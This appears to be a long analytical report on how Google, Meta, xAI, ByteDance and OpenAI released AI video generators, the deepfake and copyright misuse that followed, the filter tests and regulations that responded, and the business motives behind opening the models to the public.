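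Johnson used her own face, so her test shows how convincing the results can be, but not whether Omni would have refused a stranger's face. She apparently didn't need an avatar, so someone who had filmed the colleague at the party could try the same method, and he would be protected only by whatever filters Google applies to uploads. Neither hands-on test measured how often those filters block videos of other people, and no independent audit of Omni seems to have done so.

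### Slower misuse, or less visible misuse?

Google's gradual release of Veo 3 probably reduced the number of people who could misuse it in the first weeks, but it did not prevent widely seen abuse. The racist clips spread on TikTok, where viewers need no Google subscription, while Veo 3 was still mainly a product for paying subscribers. There might have been far more clips if the model had been free from the start, but nobody outside Google can check, because the company does not appear to have published how many Veo requests it blocked or how many accounts it closed at each stage.

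There is better reason to think that Google's approach makes misuse harder to see. The Sora app had a public feed where a reporter could watch what people were making. Videos from Veo and Omni end up among everything else on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, so someone has to recognise them first. In 2025 that was fairly easy, thanks to the eight-second limit and the label in the corner. Omni clips can run for 15 seconds, or 40 with extensions, and the marks that Google describes for them are SynthID and C2PA metadata, neither of which a viewer can see. A researcher who wanted to repeat the Media Matters search would have to pick out suspicious clips by eye and check them one at a time in the Gemini app. (At launch Google also promised checks in Chrome and Search, but its product page still listed those as "coming soon" in November.)

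For that reason, the lack of a report on Omni like the one from Media Matters is weak evidence that people are behaving better. Omni has been free on YouTube since its first week, so price and country limits did less to prevent misuse than they did with Veo 3.

Withholding a feature looks like a stronger safeguard than a paywall, which lets in anyone willing to pay, or a filter, which has to classify every request correctly. When Google switches off speech editing, no subscriber can use it, however they word the prompt, unless another feature such as scene extension offers a way around the restriction. Google has apparently kept speech editing off for more than five months, while raising the limits on length, resolution and free use.

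## What did Meta, xAI and ByteDance do, and with what results?

Meta, xAI and ByteDance all brought new video generators to consumers between August 2025 and April 2026. Meta held its own model back for a year, then launched a video feed built largely on other companies' technology. xAI offered a setting for sexual content. ByteDance released a model that could imitate film stars and studio characters, and added filters after legal threats from Hollywood. None of the three appears to have published a system card for its video model, so there are no official block rates to compare with what happened after launch.

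### Meta: a model held back, then a feed

In October 2024, Meta presented Movie Gen, a set of models for making and editing video with sound. The paper, *Movie Gen* (Polyak and colleagues, 2024), described a video model with 30 billion parameters that made clips of up to 16 seconds, and a smaller model for the soundtrack. A special version could use one photo of a person to make a video of that person in a new scene. Meta had demonstrated something close to Sora's cameo feature a year before OpenAI launched it.

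Meta did not offer Movie Gen to the public. Chris Cox, its chief product officer, wrote that the model was still too expensive and too slow to be a product. Company spokespeople told Reuters that Meta had let outside developers use its Llama language models freely but was unlikely to do the same with Movie Gen, because it weighed the risks of each model separately. They would not discuss its conclusions about Movie Gen's risks.

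A few filmmakers tried Movie Gen through the horror studio Blumhouse. In June 2025 Meta added a simple video editor to its AI app, saying the Movie Gen research had inspired the editor. Users could restyle ten seconds of their own footage by choosing from about 50 preset changes, such as a new outfit or setting. A preset menu is a strong safeguard because users can't type harmful requests, but it also makes the tool very limited.

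Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI videos inside the Meta AI app, on 25 September 2025, five days before the Sora app launched. People could make clips from scratch, start from material they already had, or remix someone else's video, then post the result to Instagram or Facebook. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that Meta was working with the image-model companies Midjourney and Black Forest Labs on the early version while continuing to develop its own models.

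At launch, Meta announced no equivalent of cameo for Vibes, though a user's own material could include a photo of somebody else.

Little usage data is available. According to TechCrunch, the analytics company Similarweb estimated that the Meta AI app had 2.7 million daily users on 17 October 2025, up from about 775,000 four weeks earlier. The estimate includes people who only used the chatbot, and some of the growth may have come from people who wanted to try Sora but had no invitation. When Meta brought Vibes to Europe in November, it said that image and video creation in the app had grown more than tenfold, but gave no starting figure. By February 2026, Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app, which suggests that it was satisfied with the early results.

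A year later, Wang used a competitor's face in an advertisement. In early November, he posted an AI-generated clip on Instagram to promote Muse, Meta's AI agent, according to gen-ai.news' *Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram* (2026), which summarizes a report by The Verge. The clip showed Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in face paint and a furry hooded suit that made him look like the Muse mascot, Jolly. He was on a video call with Wang, Jolly and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The post did not clearly disclose that the video was synthetic.

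Probably few viewers mistook the clip for a real call, and Altman can respond more easily than most people. It is unclear whether he had agreed to it or which tool made it. But Meta has to persuade ordinary users to label AI videos and respect other people's likenesses, and one of its most senior executives seems to have done neither on Meta's own platform.

### xAI: Grok Imagine and the "spicy" setting

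xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and it also controls the social network X. In early August 2025 it launched Grok Imagine, which makes pictures from text and turns pictures into short videos. Paying subscribers got it first, and within days xAI also let people in the United States use it for free. For videos, users could choose between several modes, one of which was called "spicy". xAI had published model cards for some of its language models, but it does not appear to have done so for Grok Imagine.

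Jess Weatherbed of The Verge tested it that week. She asked for pictures of Taylor Swift at a music festival, picked one and turned it into a video in spicy mode. She had not asked for nudity, but in the video Swift tore off her clothes and danced. xAI's own policy banned pornographic depictions of real people, but its product did not enforce that rule in a very simple case. The sexual content appeared only when the still became a video, so a check on the picture alone would have missed it.

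The larger scandal began in late December 2025 and mostly involved still images. On X, users could reply to a photo someone else had posted and ask Grok to edit it. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the result in the same thread, where the woman in the photo and her followers could see it.

Several groups tried to count these images:

| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
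|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | A random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images Grok posted on X over 11 days | About 3 million sexualised images, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children |
| The New York Times | About 4.4 million images Grok posted on X over nine days, with AI models sorting a large sample | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
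| AI Forensics | About 20,000 images Grok made between 25 December and 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| AI Forensics, for WIRED | About 800 archived pictures and videos from Grok's own website and app | Overwhelmingly sexual; nearly 10% seemed to involve minors |

In *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), the campaign group CCDH found that about 65% of its sample was sexualised, which it scaled up to about 3 million of 4.6 million pictures. Its estimate for children rests on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

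That estimate defines "sexualised" broadly, including people in swimwear or underwear. CCDH did not examine the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell how many of the people were real, had consented, or were already wearing a bikini. The New York Times counted only women, which explains part of the gap between the two totals. Even if only a tenth of the lower total showed real women who had not consented, that would be 180,000 images in nine days.

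There is no comparable count for video. xAI wrote in February 2026 that people had made 1.245 billion videos with Grok Imagine in the previous 30 days, but no outside group has sampled them. The 800 files that AI Forensics examined for WIRED included videos, some of them much more graphic than the pictures on X. These files came from archived links that people had shared, so they show what Grok could produce but are weak evidence of how often it did so.

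### What xAI changed

On 9 January 2026 xAI restricted image requests in replies on X to paying subscribers. Others could still use the app and website. Five days later X announced that it had blocked all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing. It also promised to block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

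Reuters tested the new limits with photos of its own reporters, fully clothed. In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, even though Reuters specified in many of them that the person had not consented or was vulnerable. In a second round near the end of the month, it did so for 29 of 43, so the block rate rose from 18% to 33%. The test was small and covered only stills, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all refused the same prompts, so filters that could stop these requests clearly existed.

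Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, then restored access within weeks after receiving assurances about safeguards. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images on 16 January. The European Commission began proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, on 26 January, and the Irish data protection authority followed in February.

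The blocks worked faster than the investigations could. A company loses users as soon as a country cuts off its service, whereas a regulator has to establish what the company knew and whether its precautions were adequate. That is harder without a system card, because xAI had published no tests of its video model that regulators or anyone else could use to judge the company.

### The laws on sexual deepfakes

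The United States already had a law against sexual deepfakes when the images spread on X. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, before Grok Imagine existed. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent, including an AI-made image that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

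The Act also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up the process, so this requirement did not yet apply during the worst weeks on X. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces it.

The law has two important gaps. It defines an intimate image mainly by nudity or sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures in the CCDH estimate probably fall outside it. It also covers publishing such images, not making them. Someone who makes a sexual video of an adult colleague and keeps it on a phone has not broken this law, and neither has the company whose model made it. In Britain, it has been a crime since February 2026 to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to.

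The European Union has banned "nudification" apps, which make sexual or nude images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The EU added it to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, through an amendment that came into force in July. Companies that break the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

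This ban is easiest to enforce against apps that only undress people. A general video generator is a harder case because nearly all of its uses are legal, and regulators will have to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. That could give developers a reason to measure and document their block rates. After three days, the ban has no enforcement record yet.

### ByteDance: Seedance 2.0 and Hollywood

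ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released Seedance 2.0 in China in the second week of February 2026 through its video-editing app Jianying. TechSpot reported that the model made clips of up to 15 seconds and that ByteDance planned to release it elsewhere through CapCut, the app's international version.

The first problem arose when a Chinese technology reviewer found that the model could closely imitate his voice from only a photo of his face. ByteDance suspended the feature, according to the news site TechNode, and began to require a live identity check before anyone could make a digital double. ByteDance responded quickly to this serious flaw, but only after a reviewer found it in a model people were already using.

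On 11 February the Irish director Ruairí Robinson posted a clip of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop, which he said had taken a two-line prompt. A screenwriter of the *Deadpool* films responded, "it's likely over for us". Other users shared clips of Spider-Man, Darth Vader and SpongeBob SquarePants, and Disney and Paramount Skydance sent cease-and-desist letters, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI "clip art"* (2026).

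ByteDance responded, in a statement quoted by Screen Daily, that it was "taking steps to strengthen current safeguards" against unauthorised use of intellectual property and likeness. The wording implies that some safeguards were in place at launch. If so, they did not block the likenesses of two world-famous people.

On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter alleging "pervasive and widespread infringement". It was the MPA's first such letter to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). Japan also opened an investigation, according to the OECD's *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation* (2026). In March US senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch demanded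 that ByteDance shut down Seedance 2.0. The announcement from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, accused the company of releasing the model without any effort to license its training material or prevent infringing videos.

The studios demanded that ByteDance stop users from making clips of their characters and stop training its models on copyrighted films, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Filters can meet the first demand but not the second, because blocking clips of Darth Vader doesn't remove what the model learned from the films. Only retraining without the films, or getting a licence to use them, would meet the second demand.

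### The filters and the delay

ByteDance first added filters in China, and they blocked too much. Heise's *Copyright trouble* reported that paying customers complained that the service rejected prompts unrelated to copyrighted material. The strict setting in the first section's hypothetical example had the same problem.

ByteDance had planned to release Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March, as an app for consumers and a programming interface for companies. It shelved those plans while its lawyers dealt with the complaints, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch*, which relied on reporting by The Information. (A less reliable site, aiscroll, in *Seedance 2.0 Copyright Firestorm*, gives 24 February as the original date for the interface.)

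The delay was short. According to Atlas Cloud, CapCut users in Southeast Asia and parts of Latin America got the model in late March, followed by Europe on 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April. American consumers therefore waited about three weeks longer than planned. Atlas Cloud sells access to Seedance, so it has an interest in showing that the model is widely available, but the DeepLearning.AI article also describes a region-by-region release through CapCut.

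ByteDance started in markets far from the studios' lawyers and left the United States until last. This gave it time to adjust the filters where a failure would do the company less damage. That is a sensible use of a staged release, although it exposed people in those countries to any mistakes.

In CapCut, ByteDance blocked real faces and copyrighted characters. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* points out that it was unclear whether the same safeguards covered videos made through other companies' services. This matters because someone imitating a private person would start with a picture, and Seedance 2.0 was then the top-ranked model on the comparison site Artificial Analysis for turning a picture into a video with sound. The weaknesses ByteDance listed for the model were quality problems, such as distorted audio and badly rendered text.

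### Seedance 2.5 and the agreement with the studios

ByteDance launched the next version, Seedance 2.5, on 31 July 2026. According to its announcement, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the model makes clips of up to 30 seconds and can extend them several times. Users can supply up to 30 pictures, 10 videos and 10 audio recordings as references for a single clip. Any of these files could contain a real person or a studio's character, so the filters have far more to check than with a text prompt.

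In August, Deadline reported research that found Seedance 2.5 was blocking attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. The Russian site PlayGround.ru, in *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта*, concluded that ByteDance seemed to have kept its promise. WorldPing's brief on Deadline's *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes* doesn't identify the researchers or give the number of prompts they tried, and both affect how much the result means. A filter that stops all 20 prompts in a test could still let through more than one in ten in wider use.

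The finding is still believable, because famous characters are among the easiest things to block. A developer can list them and train a classifier on thousands of pictures. ByteDance also had a strong reason to get this right. The finding doesn't show whether the filters still reject as many harmless prompts as the filters in China did in the spring, or how well they protect people who aren't famous.

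On 17 August ByteDance and the MPA announced a memorandum of understanding on the use of film and television material in AI videos and images. It covers TikTok, TikTok's US joint venture, CapCut and ByteDance's image and video generation site, Dreamina, but the two sides did not disclose details, according to *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (Knapp, 2026). Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chairman, said they had been working on safeguards for several months. If so, much of the work was done before version 2.5 launched.

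In *好莱坞与AI公司首份知识产权“休战协议”* (2026), the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 called the memorandum the first intellectual-property "truce" between Hollywood and an AI company, though Disney had made its own deal with OpenAI in December 2025. ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, described the memorandum as a framework for continuing cooperation. Neither side announced that ByteDance would stop training on films, which the studios had also demanded in February.

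The studios got results in six months because they had lawyers, well-known characters and an association to negotiate for them. The colleague from the office party has none of these. If someone uploads his photo to Seedance, a filter that recognises Tom Cruise won't recognise him, so he depends on ByteDance's general block on real faces. Nobody outside the company appears to have measured how well that block works.

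## Why do labs open video models to the public?

A company's reasons for building a video generator don't explain why it gives the model away in a free app. Google built Imagen Video and Meta built Movie Gen, and both kept their models to themselves. The source of a claimed motive also matters, because OpenAI has stated some of its reasons while outsiders have inferred others from its behaviour.

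OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave several reasons in the weeks after the Sora app's launch, partly because critics demanded them. Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* (2025) contrasted the app with Altman's blog post from the previous month, which warned that a shortage of computing power might force a choice between curing cancer and teaching children. A user on X made the same complaint, and Altman's reply appears in Platformer's *What everyone is saying about Sora*. He wrote that OpenAI mostly needed capital for AI that can do science, and that almost all its research effort went into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He added that it was also nice to show people new products, make them smile and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need".

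That reply covers only some of the candidate motives:

| Motive | Who gives it | What it could explain | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating the physical world | OpenAI | Building the model | Long research, with or without public access |
| Letting society adjust | OpenAI | Releasing it early | Limits that loosen in steps, and some check on how people adapt |
| Owning a social network | OpenAI, in part | The form of the app | A separate app built around friends, with the model kept exclusive |
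| Rivalry | Mostly journalists | The timing | A launch soon after a competitor's, and no early exit |
| Revenue and investors | Altman and outsiders | Building and releasing | A working plan to charge, or fast growth to show investors |
| Feedback and training data | OpenAI in general terms, outsiders more specifically | Releasing it widely | Better products and models built from what users do |

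### Simulating the physical world

OpenAI began its launch post for Sora 2 with research, writing that the Sora team had focused since February 2024 on world simulation, which means predicting how objects and people will behave. It gave the example of a missed basketball shot. Earlier models might bend the ball's path into the hoop because the user had asked for a basket, while Sora 2 was more likely to let the ball bounce off the backboard. A model that can show only success can't reliably predict what would really happen, and OpenAI expects good simulators to help train AI that understands the physical world.

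Bill Peebles, then head of Sora, went further in *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a podcast interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, probably recorded in October 2025. He imagined scientists running biology experiments inside a future version of Sora instead of in a laboratory. He thought this would take at least one more big improvement, and compared Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the language model behind the first ChatGPT. In *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a podcast by another investment firm, a16z, Altman conceded that Sora did not look relevant to AGI, but said he would bet that really good world models would matter more than people think.

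These reasons for building Sora would hold even if nobody outside OpenAI ever used it. The company was already doing this research in February 2024, when the public could only watch sample clips. In its launch post, OpenAI presents the app as a way for people to have fun with the models it was building "along the way".

The app may even have diverted the research. Peebles told Sequoia Capital that the team sometimes chose training data, such as anime, to make the model more fun, but anime probably teaches a model little about how real objects move.

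A popular app could serve the simulator in one way, by collecting the information about people needed to simulate them. Peebles described cameo as the "lowest bandwidth" way for users to tell Sora about themselves. He expected later versions to learn about users' relationships and how they grew up, until digital copies of them could do tasks and report back. But he presented this as a long-term vision, and the app closed before OpenAI had built anything like it.

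### Letting society adjust

Peebles gave iterative deployment as OpenAI's reason for releasing Sora when it did. He said the company wanted people to know what video models could do, and to start working out rules, before much stronger ones arrived, rather than "dropping bombshells on the world" whenever its researchers made a breakthrough. Altman told a16z that the world would very soon have to deal with models that can "deepfake anyone", so it was important to give society some early experience of them. He cited ChatGPT as a precedent, saying that people had dismissed talk of AGI for years and then suddenly cared.

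The argument is reasonable but incomplete. If other companies are going to release similar models anyway, people may be better off first encountering one with watermarks, consent rules and human reviewers. But the same reasoning could justify almost any release, unless the company says what successful adjustment would look like and then checks whether it has happened.

Parts of Sora's launch fit this rationale. OpenAI started with invitations and strict upload rules, and loosened them over six months. But the public had already encountered realistic video with sound through Veo 3, released four months earlier. Racist clips apparently made with Veo 3 had drawn tens of millions of views by July. Sora added an easy way to put friends in videos with their permission. Society might well benefit from practice with this feature, but that doesn't require an endless feed.

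A set of sample clips, like the one OpenAI published in February 2024, would also have informed people, with much less risk. Altman's ChatGPT example is a fair counterargument, since people seem to take a technology more seriously once they have tried it.

It is harder to tell whether exposure made anyone more careful. When the New York Times reporter Mike Isaac posted a Sora video to his Instagram page, half a dozen friends asked whether it was really him (Isaac and Tan, 2025, *OpenAI’s new video app is jaw-dropping (for better and worse)*). OpenAI presumably wants people to learn to ask that question. But these friends knew Isaac and could message him, while a stranger who sees the clip of the drunken colleague from the office party has nobody to ask.

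Soon after the launch, Altman wrote in *Sora update #1* that with a product out, OpenAI could "do more than just theorize". In his launch-day post, he had written that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that Sora had made their lives better. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed, it would close the service. The app was supposed to ask users about their wellbeing from time to time, so OpenAI should have had some relevant data. It does not appear to have published any, and when it closed the app after just under seven months, the main reason it gave was computing power.

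### A social network of its own

The Sora team's account of the app's origins is the best evidence for any of these motives, because it describes decisions as well as intentions. Thomas Dimson, an engineering lead on Sora, had spent about seven years at Instagram and helped build its early recommendation systems. He told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI had tested social apps separately from Sora, and that most of the prototypes were "quite bad". The idea that worked came from employees with access to an unreleased image generator, who began passing pictures around, each person changing the last one. For example, a duck became a duck on somebody's head, and then everything was upside down and someone was smoking a cigarette.

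Dimson saw this as an answer to a problem he knew from Instagram, where very few people post even though posts are the most valuable thing users contribute. If AI made posting easy enough, many more people might do it.

According to Rohan Sahai, Sora's product lead, work on the app began around 4 July 2025. The team started with a plain full-screen video feed, then tried a list of ideas for remixing. Dimson did not expect cameo to work. Once it worked, cameos took over the internal test feed within days, and a week later the team was still making little else. At first the developers wondered whether this was a good sign and whether anyone outside the team would care. Sahai doubted they would have launched a feed of AI videos without that human element.

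So OpenAI was already looking for a social product, and with the new video model, it had one worth launching. Sahai told Isaac and Tan that something "somewhat social" was the best way to bring the technology to the masses. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Altman said OpenAI had considered putting Sora inside ChatGPT but decided against it because people treat ChatGPT as private, and social features might make them hesitate to confide in it.

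This motive also most directly affects how people's likenesses are used. If the main attraction is making videos of friends, the company needs users to let others put their faces in videos, and it gains from each person who agrees.

#### How much did people create?

OpenAI's executives cited usage figures as proof that the idea worked. Sahai told Sequoia Capital that almost everyone who got past the invitation code made a video on the first day. On later visits, people made something about 70% of the time, and 30% of people posted to the feed. Ten days after the launch, Peebles told the talk show TBPN that 70% of users were still creating. Altman told Stratechery that "30-something percent" of active users had been active creators in the first few days. The figures probably differ because the three men were counting different things, such as private drafts or public posts.

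Their interviewers compared these numbers with an old rule of thumb that about 1% of people on a social platform create anything. The fairest comparison is with the 30% who posted, since nobody counts the photos that Instagram users take but never upload. Even 30% is remarkably high, but Sora's first users had sought invitations to a video-making app, and the feed prompted them to make something.

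The 70% figure also doesn't measure whether people liked the app enough to stay. It covers only visits by people who came back, so it could be the same even if the app had lost nine in ten users.

#### Sharing the model with rivals

OpenAI offered Sora 2 to other developers six days after the app came out, and Peebles said they got the same model the app used. A company that mainly wanted its own network would probably have kept its best model to itself. When the hosts of TBPN asked Altman why he would give away part of his advantage, he replied that OpenAI would never build every good use of the technology and was delighted to be paid by those who built the others.

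Altman was also unsure that Sora was a social network. He told Stratechery that it was "mostly an entertainment product", although more people than he had expected were sharing jokes in small groups. He added that OpenAI might build a great social product next. OpenAI's wish for a social app explains a lot about how Sora looked and why it launched by invitation, but it doesn't seem to have been strong enough to make the company protect the app as its main business.

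### Rivalry

Journalists often described the launches as a race. The dates allow a partial test:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Rumours of an OpenAI social app |
| 20 May | Google releases Veo 3, with sound |
| About 4 July | OpenAI's team starts work on the Sora app |
| Week of 22 September | OpenAI opens the app to all its employees |
| 25 September | Meta launches Vibes |
| 30 September | OpenAI launches the Sora app |

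Vibes can't explain OpenAI's decision to build the Sora app, because it launched nearly three months after that decision. At most, it could have moved the app's launch date by a few days. Google's Veo 3 is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's sprint began about six weeks after Veo 3 launched, and Veo 3 could generate speech when the first Sora could not. Dimson said that silent clips had made the product very different. But *OpenAI's Sora 2 Lets You Put Yourself in an AI-Generated Video* (Jackson, 2025) traced the rumours of a social app to April, before Veo 3 was out.

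Dimson and Altman both played down the threat from imitators. Dimson told Sequoia Capital that he was never very afraid of competition during development, because the product rested on a series of decisions that seemed obvious only afterwards. Altman told TBPN that OpenAI was "totally okay" with others copying its ideas, and that what counted was repeatedly coming up with new ones first. When a16z's Ben Horowitz asked whether Meta had called to complain about Sora, Altman suggested that OpenAI had more reason to feel under attack. Neither man denied in these answers that OpenAI was competing, and Altman's goal of being first is itself fairly competitive.

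Timing alone can't show whether one company launched a product in response to another. Companies work in secret for months and may choose a launch date late, so two unrelated projects can look connected. A real response may take so long that nobody notices the connection. Launches may also share a cause. By the middle of 2025, video models had become good enough for short, funny clips with sound, and several companies could have spotted the same opportunity independently.

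Better evidence would be a lab's plans from before and after a rival's launch, showing a change. The closest example in Sora's history is the early 2026 decision to allow photos of other people, but only an undated BestHub post links that decision to Seedance 2.0.

Rivalry in video also would not have predicted OpenAI's exit. The company announced the closure about six weeks after Seedance 2.0 came out and eight weeks before Google launched Gemini Omni, just as the competition was getting stronger. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* described growing pressure from Anthropic's tools for coding and office work. A week before the announcement, OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, had told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. Competition probably did influence OpenAI, but by March 2026 it had become a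 reason to leave video.

### Revenue and investors

Altman's reply on X shows that he hoped to make money from Sora, but he had not settled on how. In his first update on the app, he wrote that people were making far more videos than expected, many for tiny audiences, and that OpenAI would have to "somehow make money for video generation". He told Stratechery that no advertising model could cover the cost of people making jokes to send to three friends.

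At Google's list price, a ten-second clip cost a developer about one dollar. That is about 33 cents per viewer if three friends watch it, and about a thousandth of a cent per viewer if 100,000 people do. OpenAI's own costs were surely different, but the ratio between the two cases would be the same. Advertising might cover the cost of a clip with 100,000 viewers, but not one with three. Altman concluded that some people would have to pay for each video they made.

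OpenAI designed the app to maximise video creation instead of scrolling. This seems better for users, but it was more expensive because generating a video takes much more computation than showing an existing one.

OpenAI probably did not launch Sora mainly to make money, since it had not worked out its prices first. Altman told TBPN that the company had to build something people loved before thinking about revenue. Revenue from developers came sooner, and Altman could not remember any new model's API revenue growing faster, though he gave no amount.

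Labs may also release video apps to attract investors, though this explanation is more speculative. Platformer reported that in the week Sora launched, OpenAI completed a sale of $6.6 billion of employees' shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The app is unlikely to have affected that price much, since the buyers had presumably agreed to it before they saw Sora, but the app could have helped with later fundraising. A commenter on *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, a blog post by the computer scientist Cal Newport, called the app "a desperate cash grab". Another reader asked how an app that made no money could be one. The answer might be that fast growth can attract investors long before a product makes a profit.

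Axios also connected the closure with investors, because closing the app removed an unprofitable product and a source of legal trouble ahead of a possible stock market listing. Pleasing investors could therefore explain both why OpenAI opened the app and why it closed it, so neither event is strong evidence for this motive.

Another of Altman's comments to Stratechery fits both events better. He compared OpenAI to an investor betting on a series of startups inside the company, and named Sora as an example. Such an investor doesn't need a clear revenue plan for each bet, only a chance that it will become very large, and expects to give up on many. Altman also told a16z that research almost always had priority over products for computing chips, and that Sora would not get a large share. On this view, OpenAI released Sora widely because that was the only way to find out whether it would be a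 hit, and the app was likely to lose chips to research as soon as they ran short.

### Feedback and training data

A public app shows a company how people behave on a much larger scale than a preview can. Sahai told Sequoia Capital that users were making almost seven million videos a day. The artists who tested the first Sora had made about 500,000 requests in nine months. The app's users were also more varied. Sahai had expected mostly AI enthusiasts from X, but found people of all ages, some making jokes with friends and others putting themselves in scenes that seemed meant to motivate them.

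OpenAI used what it learned to change the product. Sahai called the unfiltered feed of new videos one of his favourite sources of feedback. Within days of the launch, Altman announced changes to the rules on copyrighted characters.

It is less clear whether OpenAI wanted the data for training. CivAI's *Sora is helpful for AGI* argues that it did, because likes, views and comments would help OpenAI improve its video model and eventually build a world simulator, but CivAI is inferring this from outside the company. The closest first-hand support comes from Altman, who told a16z that ChatGPT had helped OpenAI build better models and that he expected Sora to help its research too, though he did not say how.

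The generated videos would probably make poor training material for a simulator, since they contain the current model's mistakes. OpenAI also had little need for them, because Peebles found it hard to imagine running out of video data. Records of which clips people kept, shared or remixed would be more useful, but mainly for making Sora more entertaining. For example, one of the first popular clips showed Altman stealing computer chips from a shop. People presumably liked it because it was funny, so a model would learn very little about physics from their likes.

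OpenAI does not appear to have released a later model that visibly learned from this data, so outsiders can't tell how useful the data was.

### Companies with other incentives

Google and Meta have not explained their motives as openly as OpenAI, but their businesses suggest one. Both sell advertising in feeds they own, so a video that attracts a large audience on YouTube or Instagram can earn them money even if the person who made it paid nothing. Google's release order fits this motive, since it put Veo 2 into YouTube Shorts for free in February 2025, two months before paying subscribers got it in the Gemini app. Meta let people post their Vibes clips straight to Instagram and Facebook.

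The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) called OpenAI the first major tech company to attempt a social video platform devoted entirely to fake video. OpenAI had to build an audience for the platform, Sora, from scratch, while Google and Meta could add AI clips to feeds that people already watched. Dimson, who defended his work on Instagram's ranking, said that strong advertising pressure gives a company a natural incentive to optimise for "blind consumption". Sora had no advertising, so OpenAI had less reason to keep people watching.

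Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, has a feed with 417 million daily users, but it earns money from its video generator, Kling, mostly by selling it as a tool. *China’s Kuaishou Says Kling AI Video Generator to Earn Over USD140 Million* (Lv, 2025) reported that the company expected $140 million from Kling in 2025, up from an initial target of $60 million. *Kuaishou’s Kling AI revenue tops RMB850 million in Q2* (TechNode, 2026) reported that Kling brought in more than RMB850 million (about $127 million) in the second quarter of 2026 alone, over three times as much as a year earlier.

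That appears to be the latest quarterly figure Kuaishou has reported for Kling. Brokers had forecast roughly the same amount for the third quarter, according to DoNews' *可灵增速放缓、高管离职、母公司转亏*, which would mean that Kling's rapid growth had stopped for now. Kuaishou's chief executive, Cheng Yixiao, told investors in November that Kling's sales had risen after the full launch of version 4.0, as 每经网's *快手三季报B面* (2026) reported. That launch came on 15 October, after the quarter had ended.

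Cheng named two sources of Kling's revenue: businesses that use its programming interface and professional creators who pay for subscriptions. These customers use Kling for work such as advertising and short dramas, which gives them a reason to pay for each clip that someone joking with three friends doesn't have. Altman's comment about fast-growing revenue from developers is consistent with this. If so, a company can earn money directly from video generation without offering everyone a free app.

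It isn't clear that Kling makes a profit, however. Kuaishou planned to invest RMB26 billion in 2026, up from about 11 billion the year before, mainly in computing power for Kling and its other large models. At the second-quarter rate, Kling's sales for a full year would be RMB3.4 billion, about an eighth of the planned investment. Yicai Global's *Kuaishou Sinks as Chinese Video Platform Swings to USD144 Million Loss* (2026) reported that Kuaishou as a whole lost money in the third quarter, after a profit of RMB4.5 billion a year earlier. Weak advertising and livestreaming caused part of the fall, but research spending had also risen by 42%.

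Investors apparently still believe in the business. In October they completed a $3 billion investment in Kling, which left Kuaishou owning about 68% of Kling. The link between a video model and outside capital is much clearer here than it was with Sora, because investors bought a share of the video business itself.

Anthropic doesn't make a video generator. Axios attributed the company's success to a tight focus on coding tools, which first impressed developers. Anthropic's example shows that a leading AI company can compete without offering video, and can pursue very capable AI without treating a video simulator as a necessary step. It doesn't show which motive for making video matters most, because Anthropic has no social platform to fill and its customers may also have little use for entertainment videos starring themselves.

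## What did mass access cost, and why did OpenAI close Sora?

OpenAI knew video would be expensive long before it released the Sora app. In March 2024 its technology chief, Mira Murati, said much work remained before Sora would need as little computing power as the company's image generator (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI does not appear to have published what Sora cost to run. The two best-known figures, one a magazine's estimate and the other from an anonymous source, differ by a factor of about 15.

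### The $15 million estimate

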